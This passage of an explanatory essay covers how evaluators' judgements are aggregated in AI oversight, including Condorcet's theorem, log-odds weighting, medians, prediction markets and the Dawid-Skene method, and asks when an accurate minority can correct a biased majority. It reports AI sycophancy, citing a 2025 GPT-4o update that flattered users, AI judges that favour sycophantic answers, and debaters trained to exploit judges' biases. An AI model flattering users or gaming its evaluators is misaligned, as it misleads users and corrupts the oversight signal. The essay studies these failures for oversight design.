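# When a small minority of accurate judges can correct a biased majority

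## The question, and how evaluators' judgements are combined

Developers of AI systems need to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can check the answers to some tasks, but no such check exists for much of what people ask an AI model. Developers then rely on judges, who may be paid raters, ordinary users, experts or other AI models. Judges make mistakes, often the same ones, and this becomes a problem when most of them lean the wrong way and only a few do not.

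Suppose 100 raters see the same question and two AI answers to it. One answer is correct but blunt, and the other is wrong but flatters the person who asked. Eighty of the raters lean towards the flattering answer, while the other twenty usually spot the error. If the organiser counts votes, the flattering answer wins. Recruiting another thousand raters from the same population will not help, because about eight hundred of them will lean the same way. The twenty are an accurate minority, meaning a smaller group of judges who are right clearly more often than chance on the questions at issue. The eighty are a biased majority, meaning a larger group whose errors point in the same direction and so do not cancel out. The question is what determines whether the twenty prevail.

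The eighty-to-twenty split is a harsh illustration. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people favour agreeable answers in three datasets of pairwise choices. It took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 points among users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. In all three, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the Chatbot Arena gap rose to 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer on these questions.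 The preference for agreeable answers therefore depends on the question and on who is rating, and even in the worse subsets it falls well short of eighty to twenty.

People can still give a more accurate AI model lower ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several different sets of instructions and had about 400 people each work with one version. In a separate test where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, against 59.6% for the version with no special instructions, but people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. A version that flattered heavily scored 8.7% on the same test and got ratings no better than the uninstructed one. Participants were discussing policy opinions or getting feedback on emails, so these results show what people like but provide little evidence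 about whether they can spot an error.

Whether the twenty prevail depends partly on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many judgements into one result. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines it as a function that takes one judgement from each person and returns a single collective judgement. A plurality vote returns the most common answer, the median rule returns the middle one, and the averaging rule returns the arithmetic mean. The definition also covers dictatorship, which returns one fixed person's judgement, and informal mechanisms. A market price fits it reasonably well.

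Each rule for combining judgements gives every judge an influence weight, which is how much that judge's opinion counts relative to the others'. A majority vote weights all judges equally, while a dictatorship gives one judge all the weight. Averaging falls between the two, because a judge can gain influence just by giving an extreme number. Taking the median prevents this.

### Random error and shared bias

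The standard example of successful aggregation is a weight-guessing contest that the statistician Francis Galton reported on in 1907. Around 800 people at an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Dietrich and List recount that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, an error of 0.75%, although the typical individual guess was much further off. Some people had guessed too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled.

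Errors cancel this way only when they fall on both sides of the truth. Heavily correlated judgements tend to fall on the same side, and *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* explains that even a large crowd then gains very little from aggregation. Averaging removes random error, which varies from judge to judge and from one occasion to the next with no preferred direction, but it doesn't reduce shared bias, which pushes many judges the same way.

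In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, showed that if voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance of a correct majority rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter's chance is slightly worse than even, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Eighty out of a hundred raters could do worse than a coin flip on one type of question and still be good at most of their work, because competence depends on the type of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who are right more often than not across all court cases may be wrong more often than not in cases with a lying witness who seems honest. The eighty raters could fail in a similar way when one of the answers is flattering.

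Evaluators can also make the same mistakes without talking to one another. Secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes still have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. Raters who work under the same instructions and conditions share such causes too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that these conditions may correlate the raters' bias, in which case quality control based on agreement will not remove it. In the case of the 100 raters, such quality control could make the bias worse, because an organiser who dropped raters for disagreeing with their colleagues would drop the twenty.

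Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how much a panel gains from its size. In this model each judgement combines the true quality of the thing judged, a bias that stays with the judge, and noise that is new each time. If the biases of any two judges on the panel have correlation ρ, then k judges do the bias-removing work of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take twelve evaluators with such similar training that ρ = 0.9. The denominator is 1 + 11 × 0.9 = 10.9, so the twelve remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Their noise, meanwhile, falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's verdicts become steadier, and so look more trustworthy, while staying almost as biased as one member's. The formula also covers only the part of the bias that differs between panels. If every possible judge has the same lean, as with a taste for flattery that everyone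 shared, no number of judges reduces it at all.

The same arithmetic applies to votes. A panel's errors are correlated when its members make mistakes on the same items. The effective number of votes for such a panel is the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as it does.

### Where AI oversight relies on judges

Developers use ratings in AI training mostly by fitting a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. People compare pairs of answers. Developers fit the reward model to these comparisons so that it gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. They then train the AI model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for departing too far from its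 original behaviour.

The standard fitting procedure counts every comparison equally. If the 100 raters vote 80 to 20 for the flattering answer, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 points. The twenty dissenters shrink that lead but do not reverse it, and further training pushes the AI model towards whichever answer is ahead. The practice is still current. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve the company's models.

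Something close to the imaginary case happened in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users when it should not. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

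People also disagreed about the update before its release. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later said this was the wrong decision. The parallel is imperfect, because the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem and some were more worried about tone and style. But they had noticed something that the larger group's approval did not reveal, and the company had no rule for how much weight to give their doubts.

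In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 article from OpenAI, describes the hope that a judge can follow and check an argument that he or she could never have thought of. The article also describes how debate might fail. Developers train the debaters only to win, so if a judge readily accepts statements that reinforce a bias, a skilled debater will supply them and the debate will amplify the bias. A single judge has no majority to overrule, but the problem of a biased majority returns when developers draw judges from a population. If four in five judges are prone to flattery, debaters have every reason to learn it.

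A judge panel is a group of people or models that assess the same output separately, with a rule for combining their verdicts. A panel of AI judges is an obvious substitute for the 100 raters, but its members tend to judge alike, so it provides fewer independent votes than it has members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine are equivalent to about 2.2.

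AI judges may also share people's bias towards flattery, or have a stronger one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI evaluators preferred the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Newer models may do better, but replacing people with models is not guaranteed to remove the biased majority.

### The marginal-trader argument and four routes

Election betting markets are a more hopeful precedent, because some have forecast well even though their traders were visibly partisan. In *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992) explained one such success in Iowa by distinguishing the average trader from the marginal trader, whose standing offers lie close to the market price and so help to set it. They argued that bias in the average trader does little harm if the marginal traders are unbiased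 and profit by trading against other traders' mistakes.

Similarly, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) write in *Prediction Markets* that not everyone in the market has to be rational, as long as rational traders motivate the marginal trade. Forsythe et al. (1999) suggested that relatively few such traders might be enough, but acknowledged that their election markets did not test this directly.

A vote among raters has no price and no marginal trader, so the argument does not carry over as it stands. What can carry over is the general possibility that some judges end up with more influence than their number would give them, and a market is only one way to bring that about. An accurate minority can prevail by four routes:

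1. **Stake.** The accurate judges risk more on their judgements than the others do, under a rule that gives larger stakes more influence. This requires a resolution, a later event or check that shows which judgement was right, so that the organiser can reward accuracy and make error costly. The accurate judges must also have the means and the confidence to risk more.
2. **Weight.** The organiser gives the accurate judges a larger influence weight. This requires evidence of who is accurate, for instance from earlier resolutions or from check questions, whose answers the organiser already knows and mixes in with the rest. Accuracy on those questions must carry over to the ones that matter.
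3. **Persuasion.** The accurate judges change enough of the others' minds before the count. This requires a way to communicate, reasons that the others can assess, and a majority willing to revise its view.
4. **Selection.** The organiser asks only the accurate judges. This requires evidence good enough to justify ignoring everyone else, and enough accurate judges to do the work.

Weighting judgements by stake doesn't require anyone to know in advance who the accurate judges are, because they identify themselves by how much they are prepared to lose. In the Iowa market, the marginal traders had invested more than twice as much as the others, on average. But how much people stake depends on their confidence and wealth as well as their accuracy. The economist Siemroth argues that weighting forecasts by stake can exploit better information provided that accuracy and wealth are not negatively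 related. If the eighty raters were richer, or just more confident, letting them bet could make the result worse.

Whether persuasion works depends heavily on the kind of bias the majority has. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* contrasts a judge who is biased but will adjust once someone points the bias out with a judge who is happy to have it reinforced. Some of the eighty may simply have missed the error, and one sentence from the twenty could be enough to correct them. Others may have seen the error and liked the flattering answer anyway. The twenty could also give in to the eighty.

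The same article proposes versions of both weighting and selecting judges. It suggests identifying better judges and giving them more weight or a supervisory role. It also raises the possibility of "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year. It cautions that a filter for good judges could introduce its own bias.

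Weight, selection and stake share an underlying problem. An organiser needs questions with known answers to measure who judges well, but developers most want human judgement on questions without known answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends starting in areas where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. It leaves to experiment whether a judge who does well there will also do well on questions nobody can check.

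## Theory: how much influence an accurate minority needs

### Why more votes can make the result worse

Condorcet's theorem, in its exact form, concerns an odd number n of judges choosing between two answers. They err independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, h) pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, with h running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h judges out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly h judges are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. In a large group the share of correct votes settles close to p, so P approaches 1 or 0 depending on which side of one half p lies. The convergence is quick. According to Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, thirteen judges who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority more than 99%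 of the time. By symmetry, thirteen judges who are each right 20% of the time reach a wrong majority just as reliably.

Judges usually differ in accuracy, and Grofman and colleagues give a version of the theorem that replaces p with the judges' average accuracy, however unevenly accuracy is distributed. Small groups can be exceptions. If two judges are each right 72% of the time and a third is always wrong, their average accuracy is 48%, yet the majority is right 52% of the time. But no group's majority is right more than half the time if its average accuracy is below about 47.1%.

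Suppose that 80 of the 100 raters in the example are right 35% of the time on questions where one answer flatters the user, and the other 20 are right 90% of the time. On average, the 80 cast 28 correct votes and the 20 cast 18, so the wrong answer leads 54 to 46. If all the raters err independently and a coin flip breaks ties, the correct answer wins about 19% of the time. With 800 of the less accurate raters and 200 of the more accurate ones, it wins about 0.2% of the time.

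The 0.35 applies to one type of question, and the same eighty judges may do well on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury theorem for voters whose accuracy varies in this way. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which the two are equally likely. If one question in ten misleads most judges and the rest do not, even a very large panel is right only nine times in ten.

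### The break-even weight

How much more would each of the twenty have to count? An accurate judge casts 0.9 correct votes and 0.1 wrong ones on average, a net gain of 0.8 for the correct answer. Each of the eighty produces a net loss of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. The twenty therefore prevail on average once each of them counts more than

80(0.3) / 20(0.8) = 1.5

times as much as one of the others. In general, with a accurate judges of accuracy p and b biased judges of accuracy q, the break-even weight is b(1 − 2q) / a(2p − 1).

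This figure is surprisingly low, and it depends heavily on the majority's accuracy. If the eighty were right 40% of the time, the break-even weight would be exactly 1, and at 45% the twenty would prevail with equal votes. A smaller minority needs more weight per judge. With the original accuracies, five judges facing ninety-five would each have to count more than seven times as much as a majority judge.

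The figure of 1.5 also depends on the eighty making their mistakes on different questions. If they all fall for the same flattering answer, they cast 80 wrong votes on that question, and the break-even weight rises to 80 / 16 = 5. Breaking even is also a low standard, since the correct answer then wins only about half the time. The table gives the chance that the correct answer wins at various weights, assuming that the twenty err independently.

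| Weight of each accurate judge | If the eighty err independently | On a question where all eighty are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 79% | 0% |
| 3 | 98% | 0% |
| 5 | over 99% | 53% |
| 8 | over 99% | 97% |

Giving each of the 20 accurate judges three votes would nearly solve the problem if the other 80 judges' errors were independent, but would achieve nothing if those 80 all erred together, because the correct answer would get at most 60 votes against their 80.

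### The best weights for independent judges

An organiser who knows each judge's accuracy can do better than guess at a multiplier. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, studied how a group should combine votes from people of unequal ability. If the judges err independently and the two answers are equally likely to be correct at the outset, the best rule is a weighted majority vote that gives a judge of accuracy p the weight

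ln(p / (1 − p)).

The formula comes from updating the odds one vote at a time. Before anyone votes, the odds are even. A vote from a judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds on that answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while a vote from a judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. It therefore takes six of the weaker judges to overrule one strong judge, since five multiply the odds by only about 7.6 and six multiply them by about 11.4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the organiser can add up weights as in an ordinary vote. Shapley and Grofman point out that a judge's weight under this rule doesn't depend on anyone else's accuracy or on the size of the group. The judge's power to alter the result does depend on the group, and may be total in one and nil in another.

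Their example of five judges shows that a weighted vote can be more accurate than the best judge alone. Two of the judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, and the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The weighted vote follows the two strong judges when they agree and the majority of the three weaker ones when they don't. Judges who are only slightly better than chance are therefore worth keeping, provided they do not outvote the stronger ones.

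The eighty are worse than chance, so the formula gives each of them a negative weight of ln(0.35/0.65), or about −0.62, compared with about 2.2 for each of the twenty. This means the organiser should count a vote from one of the eighty as evidence for the other answer. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, think this is reasonable for a sensor so far out of calibration that it is reliably wrong, but hope that human reviewers are seldom that bad. They also discuss setting negative weights to zero. For the 100 raters, that would leave the twenty to decide alone, and their majority would almost never be wrong.

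Giving the eighty's votes zero weight is also much safer than reversing them. The eighty misjudge flattering answers but may be competent elsewhere, so an organiser who reversed their votes on the wrong type of question would replace good judgements with bad ones.

All this assumes that the organiser knows the judges' accuracies, which takes a record of past judgements or some substitute for one. The weights need not be exact, because two sets of weights have the same effect whenever they let the same combinations of judges win. Abramowitz and colleagues consider five experts with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best rule lets the most accurate expert decide alone and is right 90% of the time, against 82% for a simple majority. If a supervisor who is right only 60% of the time sets the weights, estimating each expert's accuracy by how often the two of them agree, the group is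 right 89.8% of the time. Much of the benefit comes from ranking the experts roughly correctly and from distinguishing those who are better than chance from those who are worse.

### Scores: the mean and the median

Raters often give scores, and a minority's influence then depends a good deal on whether the scores are combined by mean or median. Suppose an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and the eighty biased judges give it 8 while the twenty accurate ones give it 3. The mean is 7 and the median is 8. If the twenty protest by giving it 0, the mean falls to 6.4, but the median stays at 8 because it depends on how many judges score below it, not on how far below they score.

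Extra weight also works differently under the two rules. If each of the twenty counts four times as much as the others, the two groups are equal and the weighted mean is 5.5, halfway between their scores. Bringing the mean down to 4 takes a weight of 16. The weighted median, by contrast, does not move at all until the weight exceeds 4, and then it drops straight to 3. An organiser who is confident about who the accurate judges are can therefore get the whole correction from the median at a fairly modest weight, whereas one who can manage only a small weight gets something from the mean and nothing from the median. (Real scores are more spread out, so a real median would move a little sooner.)

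In a large group with equal weights, the mean is right only if the judges' errors cancel, but the median can be right even if they don't. A theorem by the philosopher Michael Morreau, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to grades on an ordered scale. It shows that the median will be correct in a large enough group if each judge has less than a 50% chance of grading too high and less than a 50% chance of grading too low. If 45% of judges grade an answer too high, 40% get it right and 15% grade it too low, the median is correct and the mean may well not be. If 80 out of 100 judges grade it too high, the median is too high as well.

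### When judges make the same mistakes

The formula for panels whose members share a bias also gives the effective number of votes, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)r) for n judges whose errors have correlation r. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* presents it for a decision maker who consults several experts. Even when r is only 0.1, eighty judges provide 80/8.9, or about nine effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never bring the total above 1/r, which is ten. Twenty judges with independent errors provide twenty effective votes, more than twice as many as the eighty correlated judges.

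A vote count doesn't make this adjustment. The eighty still have 80 votes even when they all err together, so the break-even weight rose from 1.5 to 5 in that case.

Correlation between members' judgments usually hurts a group whose members are better than chance. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, assume that every pair of jurors has the same correlation and that there is no further dependence among them. By their formula, three independent jurors who are each right 55% of the time reach a correct majority 57.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 53.8%, which is worse than one juror alone.

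The effect is partly reversed for the eighty, who are worse than chance. If they always voted together, the correct answer would win 35% of the time under equal votes, up from 19% when they erred independently. But when they were wrong, the minority would find it much harder to outvote them.

For a group like this, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs, so that votes are correlated within a bloc and roughly independent between blocs. The organiser finds the best rule inside each bloc and then gives the bloc a single log-odds weight, as if it were one judge. If the eighty always voted together but were more accurate, right 60% of the time, their bloc would get a weight of about 0.4. A single independent judge who is right 90% of the time would get 2.2, more than five times as much as all eighty combined.

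An organiser who is still recruiting voters may do well to look for independence as well as accuracy. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, models correlation through an "opinion leader", an outside influence whose choice each voter copies with some probability. Suppose that voters deciding on their own are 40 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, and that they copy the leader 10% of the time. If the leader favours a wrong answer, cutting the copying to just under 4% protects the group as much as raising the 40-point lead to 50 points. The result concerns a guaranteed minimum, not the typical outcome, but it gives a rough idea of how gains in independence compare with gains in accuracy.

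### Prices as weighted averages

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and people read the price as the probability of the event. Each trader's influence on the price depends on how much he or she bets, not on a weight that someone assigns.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives the market price when every trader maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. These traders never stake everything, because losing it all would be infinitely bad on a logarithmic scale, and they bet a larger share of their wealth the further the price is from their own belief. If they all take the price as given, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

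Suppose that the event has a true probability of 0.7. Traders with 80% of the wealth believe 0.3, and traders with the other 20% believe 0.7. The price is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

If the market holds $100 altogether, the accurate traders see a contract worth 70 cents on sale for 38, and stake (0.7 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 52%, of their $20. That buys about 27 contracts. The biased traders think 38 cents is only slightly too high, so they stake just 21% of their $80 against the event. At 62 cents each, that also buys about 27 contracts, so supply equals demand.

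The accurate traders bet a much larger share of their wealth than the other traders do, but their influence on the price equals their share of the total wealth. The price would pass 0.5 only if they held more than half of the money. On a single question, this kind of market is therefore not especially good at identifying the accurate minority.

The accurate group's advantage comes from repeated betting. After each bet resolves, the losers pay the winners, and the next price reflects the new distribution of wealth. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by belief / price. The accurate group's share of wealth grows from 20% to 0.2 × 0.7/0.38, or about 37%, and the next price is 0.45. If the event does not happen, each trader's wealth is multiplied by (1 − belief)/(1 − price). The accurate group's share then falls to about 10%, and the next price is 0.34.

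Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, with each trader's share of the wealth acting as the probability that the trader is right. After ten similar bets of which seven succeed, the odds in favour of the accurate group have grown by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 times. The exponent is four because only the surplus of successes over failures counts. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, the accurate traders end up with about 88% of the wealth and the price is about 0.65, although no trader has changed his or her mind. They also simulated a market of 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs, and the price closely tracked how often the event had occurred so far.

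Luck can delay the correction. In about 15% of ten-bet series, the event happens five times or fewer, and the accurate traders end up no richer than when they started. Over a long series, though, a biased starting majority can add only a limited amount to the market's error. The paper measures a forecast by its log loss, the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to what happened. The market's total log loss can exceed that of any one trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. This limit is about 1.6 for a trader who starts with 20% and 4.6 for one who starts with 1%, however many bets there are. An accurate trader can therefore start with a very small share and still correct the market, given enough bets.

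The minority gains influence only because bets resolve. If no one ever learned whether the event had happened, no money would change hands and the price would stay at 0.38. Past bets must also resemble new ones, because money won on one subject gives traders just as much influence on subjects they know nothing about.

Influence on the price depends on confidence as well as wealth, so accurate people who are modest about their accuracy lose much of their influence. Many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to moving one's belief part of the way towards the market price. Each belief then counts towards the price in proportion to the bettor's wealth times that fraction. If the accurate traders in the example bet a quarter of the Kelly amount while the others bet in full, the opening price is 0.32 instead of 0.38.

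### The limits of arbitrage

According to the marginal-trader argument, accurate traders can influence the price more than they would if it were a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. In the argument's strongest version, one trader is enough, provided that the trader knows the probability is 0.7, doesn't mind risk and has unlimited funds. At any price below 70 cents, this trader expects a profit on every additional contract and keeps buying, which pushes the price up to 70 cents whatever everyone else believes.

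But an informed trader would need a lot of money to hold the price at 0.7. At that price, traders who maximize expected log wealth and believe the probability is 0.3 stake 57% of their wealth against the event. To absorb those bets, the informed trader must put up about 1.33 times the biased traders' entire wealth, with a 30% chance of losing it all. Hardly anyone has that much money and is willing to take that risk.

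Economists call such obstacles the limits of arbitrage, where arbitrage means trading that profits from a wrong price and so corrects it. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, pointed out that a wrong price may get worse before it is corrected. Informed traders who dislike risk and may have to sell soon will bet less against an error if they cannot predict the mood of the misinformed traders making it. The misinformed traders may even earn more on average than informed ones, because they bear more of the risk they create.

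Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, added that informed traders mostly invest other people's money. If a fund bets against a mistaken price and the mistake grows, the fund loses money. Its clients then doubt the manager and withdraw. The fund must sell just when the opportunity is best, which pushes the price further from the truth.

A contract that pays out on a fixed date relieves some of this pressure, since the error must end by then. A trader who can wait and has not borrowed can ignore price changes in the meantime. In a market without such a date, the accurate minority may run out of money or clients before the error ends.

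### When it pays to offset others' errors and when it pays to follow them

In betting, unlike in voting, the more other people overpay for a contract, the more an informed trader earns by selling it to them, so their mistakes give the trader a reason to do the opposite. The marginal-trader argument relies on this incentive. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when more of something from others makes a person want to do less of it, and strategic complements when it makes a person want to do more. *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (Camerer and Fehr, 2006) argues that a few rational people can determine the result under substitutes, while under complements a few irrational people can lead the rational ones to imitate them. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) similarly concludes that, in economies where people differ in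 how well they form expectations, the naive have a disproportionate effect under complements.

A little algebra shows how large the difference can be. Let the eighty make choices that are 10 points too high, and let each of the twenty respond to the error E in the group's average by moving b points for every point of E. The average error is then

E = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2bE, which gives E = 8 / (1 − 0.2b).

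If the twenty ignore the others and choose correctly, b is 0 and the error is 8, as in a plain average. If they act against the others' error with b = −5, the error falls to 4, and with b = −20 it falls to 1.6. The trader with unlimited funds is the extreme case, in which b has no lower limit and the error disappears. If the twenty have reason to follow the others, the error grows to 8.9 at b = 0.5 and to 10 at b = 1, the same as if the group had no accurate people.

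A guessing game shows why rational people might follow a biased majority. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the same of one another, they all pick 0. But suppose that 80 of 100 players pick 50 without much thought, and the other 20 know it. The best choice for the 20 is then about 31, which brings the average to about 46. If they had picked 0, the average would have been 40, so by playing well they moved the group further from the result that full rationality would produce. The economists Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested the distinction between substitutes and complements in laboratory experiments.

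The way an organiser pays judges can create either situation. Suppose each of the 100 raters earns a bonus for matching the majority. The twenty accurate raters can see that the flattering answer is wrong, but they expect the other eighty to choose it, so they earn more by choosing it too, and the vote becomes 100 to 0. If the bonus instead depends on a later check of the facts, the twenty have good reason to vote for the correct answer. They still lose 80 to 20 under equal votes, because voters, unlike bettors, can't give their answer more weight when the others are further from the truth.

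## Theory: finding the accurate judges when the majority is wrong

An organiser who doesn't know which judges are accurate can't use the log-odds weights. Without the right answers, the obvious substitute is to look at which judges agree with each other. This works well when most judges are accurate, but it can make the group's answers much worse when most of them share a bias.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

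The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It estimates the correct answers and the judges' reliability together. For questions with two possible answers, it works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Score each judge by how often he or she gave the provisional answer.
3. Work out the answers again, this time giving each judge a log-odds weight based on that score.
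4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The full version estimates a separate error rate for each possible answer, so it can also detect a judge who approves too often or too rarely. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels", but notes that it was among the best performers in several earlier comparisons.

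A reliable judge can score badly on agreement with colleagues if those colleagues are unreliable. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (Swanson, Lukin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reliable annotator who shares questions with five others, three of them very unreliable, and who will therefore look dubious on any score based on agreement with those five. In the paper's sarcasm data, the more elaborate weighting methods did not clearly beat a simple majority.

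Suppose the organiser applies the Dawid-Skene method to the 100 raters on a large batch of questions where one answer flatters the user. As before, the eighty are right 35% of the time, the twenty are right 90% of the time, and all of them err independently. The majority is right on 19% of the questions. Measured against the majority's answers, each of the eighty appears to be right about 62% of the time and each of the twenty about 26%. Step 3 then gives each of the eighty a weight of about 0.5 and each of the twenty a weight of about −1.1, so a vote from one of the twenty counts as evidence for the other answer. After this single round, the correct answer practically never wins, which is worse than the 19% from a simple vote.

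The estimated accuracies settle at 65% for the eighty judges and 10% for the twenty, when the true figures are 35% and 90%. More data would not help, because if the two options are equally likely to be correct, both pairs of accuracies produce exactly the same pattern of votes. Choosing between them requires information from outside the votes, and starting from the majority's answers leads to the wrong pair.

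Real batches mix different types of question, which makes the failure less dramatic but harder to notice. Suppose a batch has 900 ordinary questions and 100 flattering ones. The eighty are right on 80% of the ordinary questions and none of the flattering ones, while the twenty are right on 90% of both. The majority gets practically all the ordinary questions right and all the flattering ones wrong. Scored against the majority's answers, both groups appear to be right 82% of the time. The method therefore gives everyone the same weight and still chooses the flattering answer.

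Knowing the judges' true overall accuracies, 72% and 90%, would not be enough here either. The log-odds formula would give each of the twenty about 2.3 times the weight of one of the eighty, but each needs at least five times the weight when the eighty all err together. The organiser therefore has to measure accuracy on the flattering questions separately.

### Weights that follow the consensus

Some labelling systems adjust raters' weights as they go. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes one that a company used to sort shop receipts for price statistics. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. After each weighted vote, raters who agreed with the result gain 0.1 and those who disagreed lose 0.1. Weights stay between 0 and 2.

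Beskorovainyi tested the rule in a simulation with 1,500 items and twelve artificial raters. Five experts were right 85 to 97% of the time, five mediocre raters 58 to 72%, and the other two 35 to 50%. With three votes per item, the rule exactly matched a simple majority vote. It beat the majority by less than one percentage point with five votes and by about two with seven. The Dawid-Skene method beat the majority by six to seven points.

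The rule had so little effect because the weights hit their upper limit of 2. A rater's weight drifts towards that limit if the rater agrees with the consensus more often than not, and the median final weight was 2.0 for both the experts and the mediocre raters. With three votes per item, even the two worst raters ended at a median of 1.9, probably because each rater's own vote made up a third of the consensus used to score that rater.

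These twelve raters were right about 72% of the time on average, so the simulation tested the two methods on a mostly accurate crowd, not on a biased majority. If the eighty all chose the same flattering wrong answer to each question, the updating rule would raise each of them to the maximum weight within ten questions. Each of the twenty would lose 0.08 per question on average and have almost no weight left after about thirteen questions.

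The company's design also lets a trained model join the vote once it passes a quality test, with the same starting weight and updates as the other voters. Beskorovainyi warns that the model may reinforce its own errors. If the majority is biased, a model trained on its labels would in effect add another biased vote.

### Check questions

The most direct remedy is to mix in check questions, whose answers are already known. Braylan and colleagues report that even a few of these can improve the estimates, and they cite earlier researchers who consider them essential when annotators have a systematic bias.

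Twenty questions is a reasonable minimum for telling a judge who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, the better judge fails about 4% of the time and the weaker one passes about 5% of the time. Using 40 questions and a pass mark of 31 cuts these error rates to about 0.5% and 1.6%.

Whether a 5% error rate is good enough depends on how rare accurate judges are. If 20 of 100 raters are right 90% of the time and the others 60%, about 19 of the accurate raters and 4 of the others will pass. If only 5 are accurate, about 5 accurate raters and 5 others will pass, so only about half of the raters the organiser selects will be accurate ones.

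The type of check question matters even more than the number. Seven flattering questions, which the eighty get right 35% of the time, separate the two groups about as well as the twenty questions in the previous example if the pass mark is five. With ordinary questions, which the eighty get right 80% of the time, it would take about 130, and the organiser would still learn little about who resists flattery.

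Check questions take fairly little work to write, because everyone can answer the same twenty. But 100 raters then make 2,000 judgements on questions whose answers the organiser already has, and raters who compare notes can pass without being accurate. The answer key must also be right, because if the person who wrote it favours flattery as much as the eighty raters do, the test will select the wrong people.

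### A few trusted evaluations

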